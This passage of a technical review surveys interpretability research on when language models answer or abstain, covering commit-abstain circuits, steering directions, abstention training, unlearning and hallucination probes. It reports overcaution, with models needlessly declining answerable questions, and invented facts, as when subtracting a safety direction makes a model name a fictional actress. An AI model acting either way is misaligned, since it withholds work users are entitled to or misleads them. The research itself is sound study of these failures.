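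The positions of the labelled components fit this pattern. In the first 60% of layers, every model had more commitment-promoting than abstention-promoting components, and two models had no abstention-promoting components yet. But the labels are ambiguous, so these counts are too.

On average across the ten models, removing the abstention-promoting components switched 17.1% of test replies from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, while the AUROC barely changed. One would expect this if these components push towards abstention on most questions, whether or not the model can answer. The effect varied widely between models. In Llama 3.2 3B, 53% of replies switched to answering, but in four of the ten models more replies switched to abstaining than to answering.

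Removing the commitment-promoting components also made the models answer more, which the researchers call counterintuitive. On average, 31.7% of replies switched to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. The AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of random components. They conclude that the commitment-promoting components maintain the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. Given the labelling rule, some of these components may push for abstention when a question is unanswerable, which would explain the result, but the researchers don't test this.

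### Amplifying the components

In a second test, the researchers multiplied the output of circuit components by a factor $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 3$, amplifying the abstention-promoting components reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of the unanswerable questions, but raised unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of the answerable ones. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components instead reduced unnecessary abstentions to 21.0% and raised unsupported answers to 41.8%. Both kinds of component can therefore affect the decision, but each reduction in one error came with a similar increase in the other.

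At much higher settings, with $\alpha$ at 100 or more, amplifying commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated unnecessary abstention in most models. But amplifying abstention-promoting components even 1,000 times still left unsupported answers at about 26% on average. The researchers infer that commitment signals can determine the decision on their own, whereas abstention signals can only correct it. They reason that the model rescales the residual stream before each layer, so when one component is hugely amplified, the next layer receives little except that component's direction.

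The extreme settings are weak evidence for this asymmetry. The margin counts every token outside the list of 17 as an answer, so a model that produced nonsense would count as answering. This would reduce unnecessary abstentions to zero and leave the rate of unsupported answers unchanged. In seven of the ten models, the rate of unsupported answers at $\alpha = 1{,}000$ was within 0.5 percentage points of its original value, after falling at moderate settings. In the two Gemma models, this rate kept falling.

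### A better decision from the same components

The contributions of the components contain information that is lost when the model adds them up. The researchers trained a small neural network to decide from the contributions of the circuit's components whether the model should answer. Averaged over the ten models and three benchmarks, 81.4% of its decisions were correct, 12.2 percentage points more than with the model's own margin. The AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.864, so the gain isn't only due to a better cut-off. A network trained on the same number of randomly chosen components outside the circuit was right about 69% of the time, no better than the margin.

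Unnecessary abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Since half the questions were answerable, the reported accuracy implies that unsupported answers fell less, from 29.6% to about 24.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering questions that the model had needlessly declined. The gain was about 22 points on KUQ but only 7 or 8 on the other two benchmarks. It averaged 6.9 points on two benchmarks that the network hadn't seen in training.

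HaMI, an existing detector that reads the model's full activations, was correct about 79% of the time without any search for a circuit. This suggests that much of the gain comes simply from reading the model's internal state. As with Sadeghi and Becker's probe, the researchers, not the model, connected that reading to the decision to answer or abstain.

One of the study's examples also complicates the explanation that the circuit corrects too weakly. Ministral 3B read a passage saying that many of Labour's key figures had lost their seats in a Scottish election. Asked whose key figures had returned to parliament, it answered as though the question made sense. The circuit's components together contributed −5.22, clearly favouring abstention, but the overall margin was +1.37 because of a push towards answering from outside the circuit.

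### Different reasons to abstain

A model may decline because a passage lacks the answer, because the question is ambiguous, or because it doesn't know the entity. If one internal signal handled all three, training on one kind of abstention might help with the others. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) found a signal that carries over fairly well between passage-based benchmarks. They instructed Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B to reply "unanswerable" when a passage didn't contain the answer. For each layer, and for each token between the end of the question and the start of the reply, they subtracted the model's average vector on answerable questions from its average on unanswerable ones. They then added each resulting direction to the model separately and kept the one that most increased the probability of the first token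 of "unanswerable".

Used as a detector, this direction detected more than 80% of the unanswerable questions on the benchmark that produced it. On other benchmarks, that share fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for a trained classifier. The direction also worked on SelfAware, a set of questions without a definitive answer, with an F1 score of 71 to 79 out of 100 after Lavi and colleagues adjusted the cut-off. (F1 combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.) It did less well on questions with false premises, scoring 59 to 62.

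Steering with the direction changed how often the models abstained but did not make them more selective. At the highest strength, they abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. When the direction was subtracted, abstention fell to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. Activations along the direction distinguish the two kinds of question, but adding it at high strength mostly makes the models say "unanswerable".

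Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for Qwen3 4B to decline a request: ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety. They built pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible. For ambiguity, one prompt asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out and the other specifies the 2006 film. For missing knowledge, one asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other asks about an invented novel called *Starlight Reverie*. For safety, one asks for instructions on picking a lock and the other for a weekly meal plan. For each reason, they averaged the vectors at the end of the prompt over each side of 64 pairs and subtracted one average from the other, which gave one direction per reason.

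Itai and colleagues could raise or lower abstention on each kind of question by steering along its direction in the middle layers. The most effective directions had cosines of 0.163 between ambiguity and knowledge, 0.190 between knowledge and safety, and 0.092 between ambiguity and safety. These are small (angles of 79 to 85 degrees) but well above the roughly 0.02 expected from random directions in this model. The steering results are more informative than the cosines, because small cosines don't rule out strong effects, as the familiarity steering in Gemma 4 showed.

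Steering along the ambiguity direction changed abstention on questions about invented entities but not on harmful requests, while steering along either of the other two directions affected all three kinds of question. In one example, the model abstained when asked who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, because it didn't recall any such character. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, it named a fictional actress, Emily Lacey. An edit meant to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests could therefore also make it invent more facts.

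Itai and colleagues suggest that the three directions partly overlap. They cite a 2026 comparison by Son and colleagues, which found that refusals based on knowledge and on safety share a dominant component and differ mainly in late layers. This would fit a model in which separate detectors feed a common tendency to decline. The knowledge direction is closest to recognition, since its pairs differ essentially only in the name. However, all its unknown entities are invented, and Itai and colleagues tested the directions on pairs built the same way as those that produced them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same direction would affect abstention on real but obscure entities.

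### Knowing that a problem is unsolvable and saying so

Mathematics makes it easier to separate what a model represents internally from what it outputs, because a problem is either solvable or not. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing information or adding a contradiction. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170 when asked how many licence plates have two letters that are different but must also be the same.

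The researchers trained two probes on tokens spread across the models' replies. The knowledge probe predicts whether a problem is unsolvable, and the verbalisation probe predicts whether the reply treats it as unsolvable. On the licence-plate problem, the knowledge probe predicted "unsolvable" and the verbalisation probe predicted "solved". Across seven models, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.872 for the knowledge probe and from 0.831 to 0.937 for the verbalisation probe. The cosine between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.255 to 0.647, so they overlap but are distinct.

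When the prompt suggested that a problem was probably unsolvable, the models abstained more, and the verbalisation probe's predictions changed the most. In Gemma 4 31B, only the verbalisation probe's prediction changed on 55.2% of unsolvable problems, and only the knowledge probe's changed on 8.4%. This suggests that the model had often already detected the problem's flaw and that the prompt made it more likely to mention it.

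Steering tests whether these signals can affect abstention. In Qwen3 4B, steering along either direction made the model abandon many problems that it could solve. Xiros and colleagues then steered only at tokens where the knowledge probe predicted that the problem was unsolvable. This still increased abstention on unsolvable problems and did much less harm to performance on solvable ones. The same method worked in Qwen3 30B. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B also contain both signals, but although steering changed the signals as intended, it had no detectable effect on abstention at any strength. Similarly, some models can distinguish invented names from real ones but never say "I don't know".

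### From the first token to a paragraph

The commit-abstain margin is measured before the reply begins. For a request about Wilson Brown's career, it would show whether the model is about to abstain or begin a biography. For a request about Michael Jordan, it should correctly favour answering, but it doesn't show whether the model will later invent a detail such as a teammate's height.

Any claim that the same circuit governs decisions in the middle of a paragraph is therefore an inference. The most relevant evidence in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* comes from a small group of replies in which a model began to answer and then reversed. The researchers report that the circuit's signals track these reversals, but say that what happens during generation is only partly characterised. Their benchmarks also contain few questions about unknown entities, so the study doesn't show that recognising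 a name affects the circuit.

A researcher also couldn't recompute the same margin at every token. After "He stood six feet", none of the 17 abstaining tokens is a natural continuation, so the margin would strongly favour answering whether or not the model knew the player's height. A useful version would need a set of ways to hedge or stop that changed to fit each point in the sentence. If the pattern of early commitment and late correction did hold mid-sentence, the text already written would probably add to the push towards a specific height, and the correction would have more to overcome. None of the work described here measures this.

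The mathematical replies hint that abstention need not be settled at the start. In the models that reason at length before answering, the knowledge probe was about equally accurate throughout, with a slight decline in the final answer, while the verbalisation probe became more accurate as the text went on. Some of that rise is expected because later text is more likely to contain the verdict itself. A solution to a mathematics problem also ends with an answer, which gives the model an obvious place to declare the problem unsolvable, whereas a model can finish a biography without ever having to say whether it knew the subject.

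## What abstention training changes inside the model

Yang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that most methods for teaching models to express uncertainty use short questions. Short answers are easier to mark right or wrong than paragraphs. The training data only indicate which replies are preferred, and several different changes inside the model could produce those replies. Premise 3 is that the training works through one of these changes, making abstention depend more strongly on the recognition signal.

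### How developers build the training data

The basic method is to ask a model questions that have reference answers, then train it to reply "I don't know" to the ones it got wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts the questions that the initial model answers correctly as known and the rest as unknown. It defines the goal of training as continuing to answer the known questions and abstaining on the unknown ones.

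An early form of abstention training kept the answer and added a statement of confidence. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then trained it on the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. At test time, the model stated its confidence after answering, so it was judging an answer it had already written.

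Zhang and colleagues call this ability a "meta-skill" because it carried over to questions unlike those in training. They tested it on question-answering and multiple-choice tasks, so the claim covers other short tasks but not paragraph-length answers. The results were also uneven. On unfamiliar topics in one dataset, they compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning by scoring how well each model's confidence separated its correct answers from its wrong ones. R-Tuning scored much higher with a 13-billion-parameter model (77.3 against 64.1) but lower with a 7-billion-parameter one (74.6 against 78.1).

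Later methods replace the answer itself with an abstention. Yang and colleagues had each model answer questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA ten times each. If all ten answers were correct, they made the correct answer the preferred reply and an abstention the rejected one. If any answer was wrong, they made the abstention the preferred reply and the wrong answer the rejected one. They first trained the model to imitate the preferred replies, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

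This strict rule labels a question "I don't know" unless the model answers it correctly ten times in a row. If a model gets a question right nine times out of ten, the chance of ten correct answers is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the question gets an "I don't know" label about two times in three. The benchmark that Yang and colleagues used for testing is far more lenient, since it counts a fact as unknown only if five answers are all wrong. A model that is right about a fact half the time would almost certainly learn to abstain on it, yet the test would count the fact as known in 97% of cases. Some of the "needless" abstention after training therefore results from how the training questions were labeled.

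*K2-Horizon* assigned the label based on the question rather than the model's performance. It replaced the answer with "[IDK]" for questions that depend on a particular source or an unstated date, such as those about the calories in a particular product or a current statistic. It kept the answers to questions about general facts and clearly dated historical facts.

The trained model's own knowledge affects its training only later, and only partly. For supervised training, the developers generated four replies to each question with a prompt that allowed abstention, and kept only the fully correct answers and the abstentions. They mostly used other developers' models to generate the data for their last supervised stage, so some abstentions in it may reflect what those models didn't know. In reinforcement learning, a reply to a question with a reference answer earned 1 if it was correct, 0 if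 it was wrong and 0.25 if it abstained. For a question labelled "[IDK]", abstaining earned 1 and any answer earned 0.

These rewards determine when abstaining pays. Suppose that the model gives a question a probability $q$ of carrying the "[IDK]" label and would otherwise answer correctly with probability $p$. Answering earns $(1-q)\,p$ on average and abstaining earns $0.25\,(1-q) + q$, so the model should answer only if

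$$p > 0.25 + \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

When a question is clearly answerable ($q = 0$), the model should answer if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. At $q = 0.2$, that threshold rises to 50%. Half of the factual questions in this stage were labelled "[IDK]", and a model that couldn't tell them from the rest ($q = 0.5$) would do best by abstaining on every question. The rewards therefore encourage some abstention for lack of knowledge, but they give a larger incentive to recognise faulty questions.

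On a benchmark of factual recall and hallucination, this stage raised the non-hallucination score of *K2-Horizon*'s largest model from 15.1 to 20.8, while accuracy stayed at about 24%. The score rose to 34.9 after the developers merged the resulting weights with those of four other specialists, trained on search, knowledge work, tool use and reasoning. Most of the improvement appeared after the merge, and the developers don't explain why. That part is hard to attribute to the labels on the questions.

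### Three things that training could alter

If a model abstains more often on short questions after training, its recognition signal may have changed so that more names register as unfamiliar. The signal may also be the same but have more influence on abstention. Or the model may have learned to abstain on prompts that look like the training questions. The table lists the results expected from each change.

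| What training changes | Inside the model | When a user asks for a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| The recognition signal | The same name gives a different reading after training, whatever the question | Abstention rises for names whose reading moved towards "unknown" |
| The link from signal to abstention | Readings stay the same, but a given reading leads to more abstention | Abstention rises at the start of a reply about an unknown entity, and later in the paragraph only if the link operates there too |
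| A habit tied to the format | Readings and link stay the same, but prompts like the training questions favour abstention | Little or no change |

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3 8B with a reward that gives an explicit statement of uncertainty the same score as a correct answer, and gives a wrong answer zero. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On a second benchmark, it abstained on 27.5% of the questions and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. The model mostly declined questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. If it had declined known and unknown questions equally often, its accuracy on the questions it still answered would not have changed.

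Those abstentions must depend on something related to knowledge, though not necessarily on recognition of the entity. A subtler form of the format habit could still explain them: the model may learn to base abstention on its knowledge when a prompt looks like a trivia question, but not when a user asks for a biography. On short questions, this would look exactly like a stronger link from signal to abstention, so only testing a different format could distinguish the two.

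### Evidence that the signal comes before the training

Recognition signals seem to exist in language models before abstention training. Ferrando and colleagues steered abstention in chat models with latents from SAEs trained on base models, and the largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models distinguish real names from invented ones without ever abstaining. Training therefore doesn't need to create a recognition signal, and a developer could plausibly increase abstention by connecting the existing signal to the output. These findings don't rule out that training also changes the signal's strength.

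*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports that the angle between the directions that detect invented entities and those that produce refusals is the same before and after instruction tuning. Training therefore does not seem to have turned one towards the other. This is only weak evidence against training having strengthened the link between them, because the familiarity steering in Gemma 4 showed that such angles are a poor guide to how strongly one direction influences the other.

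Yang and colleagues' training method narrows the possibilities a little. They changed only the attention layers' query matrices, which determine which tokens a head attends to, and value matrices, which determine what it copies from them. They left the MLPs alone because earlier research suggests that MLPs store much of a model's factual knowledge. The training could therefore have changed how later tokens draw information from a name, which fits a stronger link. It could also have changed recognition, because attention helps combine the parts of a name in the early layers. Yang and colleagues measured only the models' replies, so their results don't settle which happened.

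A direct test would measure the model's familiarity signal for the same names before and after abstention training, then copy ordinary values of that signal between prompts in both versions, as Che and Li did in models without this training. Different measurements after training would mean that training changed recognition. If the measurements stayed the same but a copied value caused more abstention than before, training strengthened the link between familiarity and abstention.

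### Moving a name to the "unknown" side

Unlearning means removing a model's knowledge of a chosen subject without retraining it from scratch. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the recognition signal to do this in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They tried to make a real person's name look like the name of somebody the model had never encountered, using the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

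They began with people from sources such as Wikipedia and fictional people from a dataset of invented ones, and looked in every layer for latents whose firing rates differed by more than 0.4 between the two groups. This is close to the search by Ferrando and colleagues, except that the labels come from where the names were found and not from quizzing the model. The latents could therefore partly reflect whether a name looks invented. Yamashita and colleagues then fed the model only the name to be forgotten and adjusted its weights, one randomly chosen layer at a time, to reduce the loss

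$$\mathcal{L}_l = \sum_{j \in K_l} \max(z_j + c,\; 0) + \sum_{j \in U_l} \max(c - z_j,\; 0).$$

Here $K_l$ and $U_l$ are the known-entity and unknown-entity latents in layer $l$, $z_j$ is the input to latent $j$ at the entity token before the SAE applies its activation function, and $c$ is a target set to 1. A known-entity latent with an input of 3 adds 4 to the loss, and it adds nothing once its input falls to −1. An unknown-entity latent with an input of −2 adds 3, and it adds nothing once its input reaches 1. Training therefore has a definite end point, unlike methods that keep lowering the probability of the correct answers.

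The test used three kinds of prompt about 100 people: sentences with a missing fact, questions, and adversarial prompts designed to draw out knowledge that a model has but doesn't reveal. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained the correct fact. For comparison, it includes results from pushing the activations at the entity token in a random direction.

| Model | Prompt | Before | After random push | After changing recognition latents |
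|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Missing fact | 80.7 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Question | 80.3 | 49.4 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adversarial | 82.4 | 64.5 | 56.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Missing fact | 84.6 | 78.2 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Question | 77.4 | 73.4 | 48.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Adversarial | 78.2 | 73.8 | 62.6 |

Yamashita and colleagues trained on a bare name, but recall fell on all three kinds of prompt. Accuracy on facts about other subjects fell by less than two points, partly because they stopped training before it dropped by more than 10%. The random push helps test whether recognition is responsible. In Gemma it had only about a fifth of the effect, which suggests that the direction of the change matters. In Llama it had about 70% of the effect, so much of the lost recall there may come from disturbing the vector from which later layers read facts.

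The experiment doesn't show that the model abstains when it no longer recognises a name. Replies are scored on whether they contain the right fact, so "I don't know" and an invented birthplace count equally as forgetting. In the Stephen King example, the altered model loses correct facts but still writes fluent text, which it could do by inventing facts. All three kinds of prompt ask for particular facts, and the main results include no scored paragraphs about the forgotten person. Because the change is at the name, we should expect it to affect a request for a biography too, but it is unclear whether the model would then decline or write a fictional life.

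The comparison methods show what can happen when training targets only a model's output. Gradient ascent trains a model to make text about a person less likely. Yamashita and colleagues applied it to Llama until it suppressed the model's correct answers about 20 people or they reached their training limit. Afterward, the known-entity latents fired somewhat less often on the names, but the unknown-entity latents did not fire more often. Words related to the person could still be read from the vector at the entity token about as often as before. So training can change what a model says about somebody without making the name register as unknown. Abstention training also sets targets for replies, not activations, so a changed recognition signal is the least likely of the three explanations, but gradient ascent is too different from abstention training to rule it out.

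### What carries over from short answers to paragraphs

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer between short and long answers. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on short questions only, on long answers only, or on a mixture with 70% long answers, using the same number of examples each time. For the long-answer data, they split a model's own paragraphs into single claims and checked each one. The preferred reply kept the correct claims and rewrote the wrong ones as statements of uncertainty. They then tested all versions on *UNCLE*, which asks about the same facts in both formats.

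| Model | Training | Unknown facts flagged as uncertain, short answers | Unknown facts flagged as uncertain, paragraphs | Known facts correct, short answers | Known facts correct, paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 2.4% | 1.1% | 89.2% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Short only | 38.6% | 13.4% | 79.5% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Long only | 71.3% | 40.7% | 61.0% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Mixed | 38.1% | 34.2% | 79.4% | 65.7% |
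| Mistral 7B | None | 3.5% | 2.2% | 89.7% | 78.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Short only | 45.8% | 10.8% | 77.0% | 79.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Long only | 58.1% | 37.8% | 62.7% | 62.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Mixed | 28.1% | 43.1% | 81.9% | 61.2% |

Training on short answers had some effect on paragraphs. In Llama, the share of unknown facts that the model flagged rose by 36 points in short answers and 12 points in paragraphs, so about a third of the gain carried over. In Mistral, about a fifth did. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on short answers doesn't benefit long ones, which is reasonable if the aim is to get more facts right. The share of facts that Llama handled properly in paragraphs, by stating known ones correctly or flagging unknown ones, was 50.7% before training and 50.5% after.

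The uncertainty that carried over to paragraphs was also less closely tied to what Llama knew. After training on short questions, Llama flagged 39% of unknown facts and about 14% of known ones in short answers, but 13% and about 9% in paragraphs. The rates for known facts are calculated from Yang and colleagues' figures, which imply that about 38% of the tested facts were unknown to Llama. If training had strengthened a link between not knowing a fact and flagging it, and that link worked equally well in both formats, Llama might have flagged fewer facts in paragraphs, but most of those should still have been unknown. The similar rates in paragraphs look more like a general readiness to hedge that carried over from the short questions. Part of the explanation may be that facts were classed as known based on short questions. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that models fail to recall some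 of these facts when they have to supply several at once, so some of the hedges on "known" facts may have been appropriate.

Training on long answers seems to improve short ones, but it also makes the models more cautious overall. Long-trained Llama flagged 71% of unknown facts in short answers, almost twice as many as short-trained Llama, but it also got far fewer known facts right (61.0% against 79.5%). In Mistral, short training worked better on short answers, with 64.1% of facts handled properly against 60.8%. The asymmetry between long-to-short and short-to-long transfer is therefore real but smaller than it appears from the flagging rates.

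The two training sets differ in subject as well as length. The short questions came from trivia, while the long ones came from collections that include biographies and descriptions of other entities. *UNCLE* includes prompts for paragraphs that introduce people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, so models trained on long answers had practised on tasks closer to the test in both subject and length. A fairer comparison would use short and long questions about the same entities for training, as *UNCLE* does for testing.

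The reported results are also inconsistent. In a separate analysis of how often a model hedges the same fact in both formats, Yang and colleagues report 40.1% for short-trained Llama, but the rates in the table imply that this model hedged only about 11% of facts in paragraphs. The table is the better guide because it gives complete results for every model and every kind of training, but the size of the transfer is less certain than the reported precision suggests.

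Prompting produced a similar gap without any change to the weights. Yang and colleagues put ten worked examples of appropriate uncertainty in the prompt. Llama then flagged 86.2% of unknown facts in short answers but 12.5% in paragraphs. For Mistral, the rates were 58.1% and 7.0%. In short answers, Llama also stated only 23.4% of the known facts correctly. Because the examples matched the test format, an unfamiliar format can't be the whole reason for the low paragraph rates. Something about writing a paragraph makes these models hedge less, and short training doesn't remove the effect.

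The wording of the request may be part of this. *UNCLE*, for example, asks for a paragraph introducing the film *V for Vendetta* that covers its duration, language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. The list resembles a form to fill in, even though the prompt also tells the model to express uncertainty. *PhantomFill* (2026) measured how often models invent values for fields that have no answer and found that the required output format could move the rate from 2% to 100%. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found a related effect in true-or-false questions. Adding an "Unknown" option raised the abstention that it attributes to the prompt by 34.5%, while changing the answer labels to letters had an effect about ten times smaller. A paragraph has no set place to abstain, which would limit transfer even if training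 had strengthened the link from recognition to abstention.

### Training on claims that the model internally believes

Another approach uses a model's internal signals to choose the training data. Studies of short questions had found that fine-tuning on correct but unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate, apparently because it learns to make claims about things it doesn't know. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested whether this also happens in long answers. The researchers sampled ten texts about each training entity from a model, split them into individual claims, and kept only the claims that a probe on the model's hidden states predicted to be true. If a text had no claims left, they replaced it with an apology saying, for example, that the model didn't know much about the entity.

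Other versions used claims checked against Wikipedia text, and all versions were tested on new entities. For biographies, the share of Mistral 7B's claims that were correct rose from 29.6% without fine-tuning to 69.5% with the Wikipedia check and 76.6% with the probe. The probe also did better than the Wikipedia check in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, even though the data it selected contained more errors. Keeping the same number of claims, chosen at random, raised Mistral's figure to 53.4%, so much of the improvement came from writing shorter texts. These results show that a model's internal state can provide useful labels for long answers, but they don't show that the trained model uses the same signal when it writes.

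The study trained and tested only on long text, so it did not measure transfer from short questions. But its tests on new subjects show that abstention can fail to transfer even when length stays the same. After training on biographies, Mistral declined to write 29.3% of biographies but only 2.5% of plot summaries and no medical definitions. A model trained on plots declined 32.2% of plot requests. Training on plots also led Mistral to decline 44.5% of biographies. Accuracy improved in all of these cases. If training had linked recognition to abstention for any entity, the results should have been more even, although models may also know more about some subjects than others.

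The fine-tuned models could also avoid errors without abstaining, by making fewer claims. Mistral's biographies averaged 63 claims before training and about 10 after training with the probe, because the researchers had cut the training texts to a small number of claims. A model writing freely about Michael Jordan can leave out a teammate's height if it is unsure, and the omission wouldn't count as "I don't know". *UNCLE* removes that option by naming the facts each paragraph must cover.

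## Recognition signals for names the model writes itself

Ferrando and colleagues, and later Che and Li, studied recognition latents at names in the prompt, such as Wilson Brown. When a model mentions a teammate in a paragraph about Michael Jordan, it chooses the name itself, and the reader needs to know whether that man really played with Jordan. Most work on long answers therefore looks for a signal that indicates whether a detail is invented, rather than whether the model can recall facts about a name.

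Four invented cases show how the two can come apart:

| Detail in a paragraph about Michael Jordan | Can the model recall other facts about the person? | Is the detail true? |
|---|---|---|
| Scottie Pippen played with him at the Chicago Bulls | Yes | Yes |
| Magic Johnson played with him at the Chicago Bulls | Yes | No |
| A little-known reserve, who really was at the Bulls, played with him | Hardly any | Yes |
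| A reserve who never existed played with him | No | No |

A signal of familiarity and a signal of invention would give matching results in the cases of Pippen and the player who never existed, but different results in the cases of Magic Johnson and the real reserve.

### A name in the prompt and the biography that follows

For names in the prompt, a probe trained on short answers can predict the accuracy of a long answer. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) gave older open models the words "This document describes" followed by a name. They averaged the residual stream at the entity token over three layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network. They then trained a probe on this average to predict what share of about five short questions on the entity the model would answer correctly. They used the same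 probe to predict the share of correct claims in biographies that the model had written. For Vicuna 13B, the probe's score correlated with accuracy at 0.60 on short questions and 0.62 in biographies.

This transfer is not very surprising, because the vector at the name doesn't depend on what the model writes afterwards. The probe has the same kind of input in both tests, and only the quantity it predicts changes. Fame may also explain much of the result. In a related test on Vicuna's biographies, a rescaled count of Wikipedia page views did almost as well as a probe trained on biographies (0.65 against 0.66).

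The score also applies to an entity as a whole. As Gottesman and Geva point out, their probe might estimate that 55% of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true, but that estimate doesn't show whether the model knows which military academy he attended. Finding errors in specific details requires reading the model's internal state where it writes them.

### Labelling the details in long answers

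Obeso and colleagues did this in five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their prompts came from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 requests for factual answers, and from LongFact++, a set about ten times as large that they built for the study. LongFact++ covers specialised topics, notable people, research literature and landmark court cases. Every prompt ended with a request for as many specific details as possible, such as names, numbers and dates.

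Obeso and colleagues removed biographies that a model explicitly declined to write, and chose famous court cases because models often declined to discuss obscure ones. These choices favour answers the model attempted, so a probe trained on the data can learn little about abstention.

Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, picked out the details in each answer and labelled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers treated the last two labels as hallucinated. A detail counted as correct only if it was right in its sentence, so Magic Johnson would count as hallucinated in the example above, however familiar his name. The marked spans had a median length of five tokens and were most often dates, people and organisations. When an error concerned a relation between real things, the pipeline tended to mark a whole phrase, such as the claim that a treaty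 failed because of opposition from Senator Henry Jackson.

The researchers audited the labels in two ways. First, a human annotator checked 50 spans by searching the web and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few spans, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 92%. Second, a language model rewrote 100 Wikipedia passages and planted 904 errors in them. The pipeline caught 729 of these (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details in unaltered text. It correctly labeled every span it marked that contained a planted error, so it missed only the errors it never marked. The researchers acknowledge that these passages are probably easier to check than a model's own inventions.

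### Training a probe on whole spans

The probe estimates the probability $p_i$ that each token belongs to a hallucinated detail. It reads a layer 95% of the way through the network, much later than the middle layers where Ferrando and colleagues found their most general recognition latents.

The labels apply to spans, but often only part of a span is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the final "02". The loss therefore has two parts:

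$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s} \mathrm{BCE}\Big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\Big).$$

BCE is a penalty that grows as a probability moves away from its label, $y_i$ is the label of token $i$, and $y_s$ is the label of span $s$. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a marked span and 1 for the rest, which greatly outnumber them. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later only from the highest score in each span.

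If the four tokens of a hallucinated "born in 2002" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the first part of the loss averages about 1.5 per token before weighting, because it pushes all four scores towards 1. The second part is only 0.1, because one high score is enough. In testing, a detail's score is likewise its highest token score.

Obeso and colleagues also trained probes together with adapters, small sets of extra weights in the layers below the probe. Adapters improve detection but change the model, so the plain linear probe is better evidence of what the original model represents. The researchers compared the probes with semantic entropy, which samples ten continuations from the point just before a detail, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. The table lists AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

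| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

At a threshold that flags 10% of the supported details in LongFact, the linear probe caught 65% of the hallucinated ones and the probe with adapters caught 72%. Errors in the labels limit how high these figures can go. Learning that some types of detail, such as page numbers, are usually wrong explains little of the probes' performance, because the AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B was broadly similar within each type.

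The signal doesn't seem to depend on the model having chosen the name. When Obeso and colleagues ran probes with adapters on text from other models, AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own text. The signal therefore looks more like an assessment of the text being processed than uncertainty that arises while the model picks a name. Recognition of a name in the prompt is also an assessment of existing text, so the two signals could be related even though their labels differ.

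### Moving a probe between short and long answers

If the same signal marks invented details in short and long answers, a probe trained on one length should work on the other. Obeso and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with linear probes trained only on short answers (TriviaQA) or only on long ones (LongFact). The long-trained probes came within 0.05 AUROC of the short-trained ones on short answers, but the short-trained probes were about 0.10 behind on long answers. More training examples improved the short-trained probes, but the gap persisted at every training set size.

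A linear probe on the same model, trained on a mixture of short and long examples, reached 0.854 on LongFact. If the long-trained probes did about as well, the gap of 0.10 would put the short-trained ones at around 0.75. That is far better than guessing but no better than perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable the text is under the model, which scored 0.76 on the same test.

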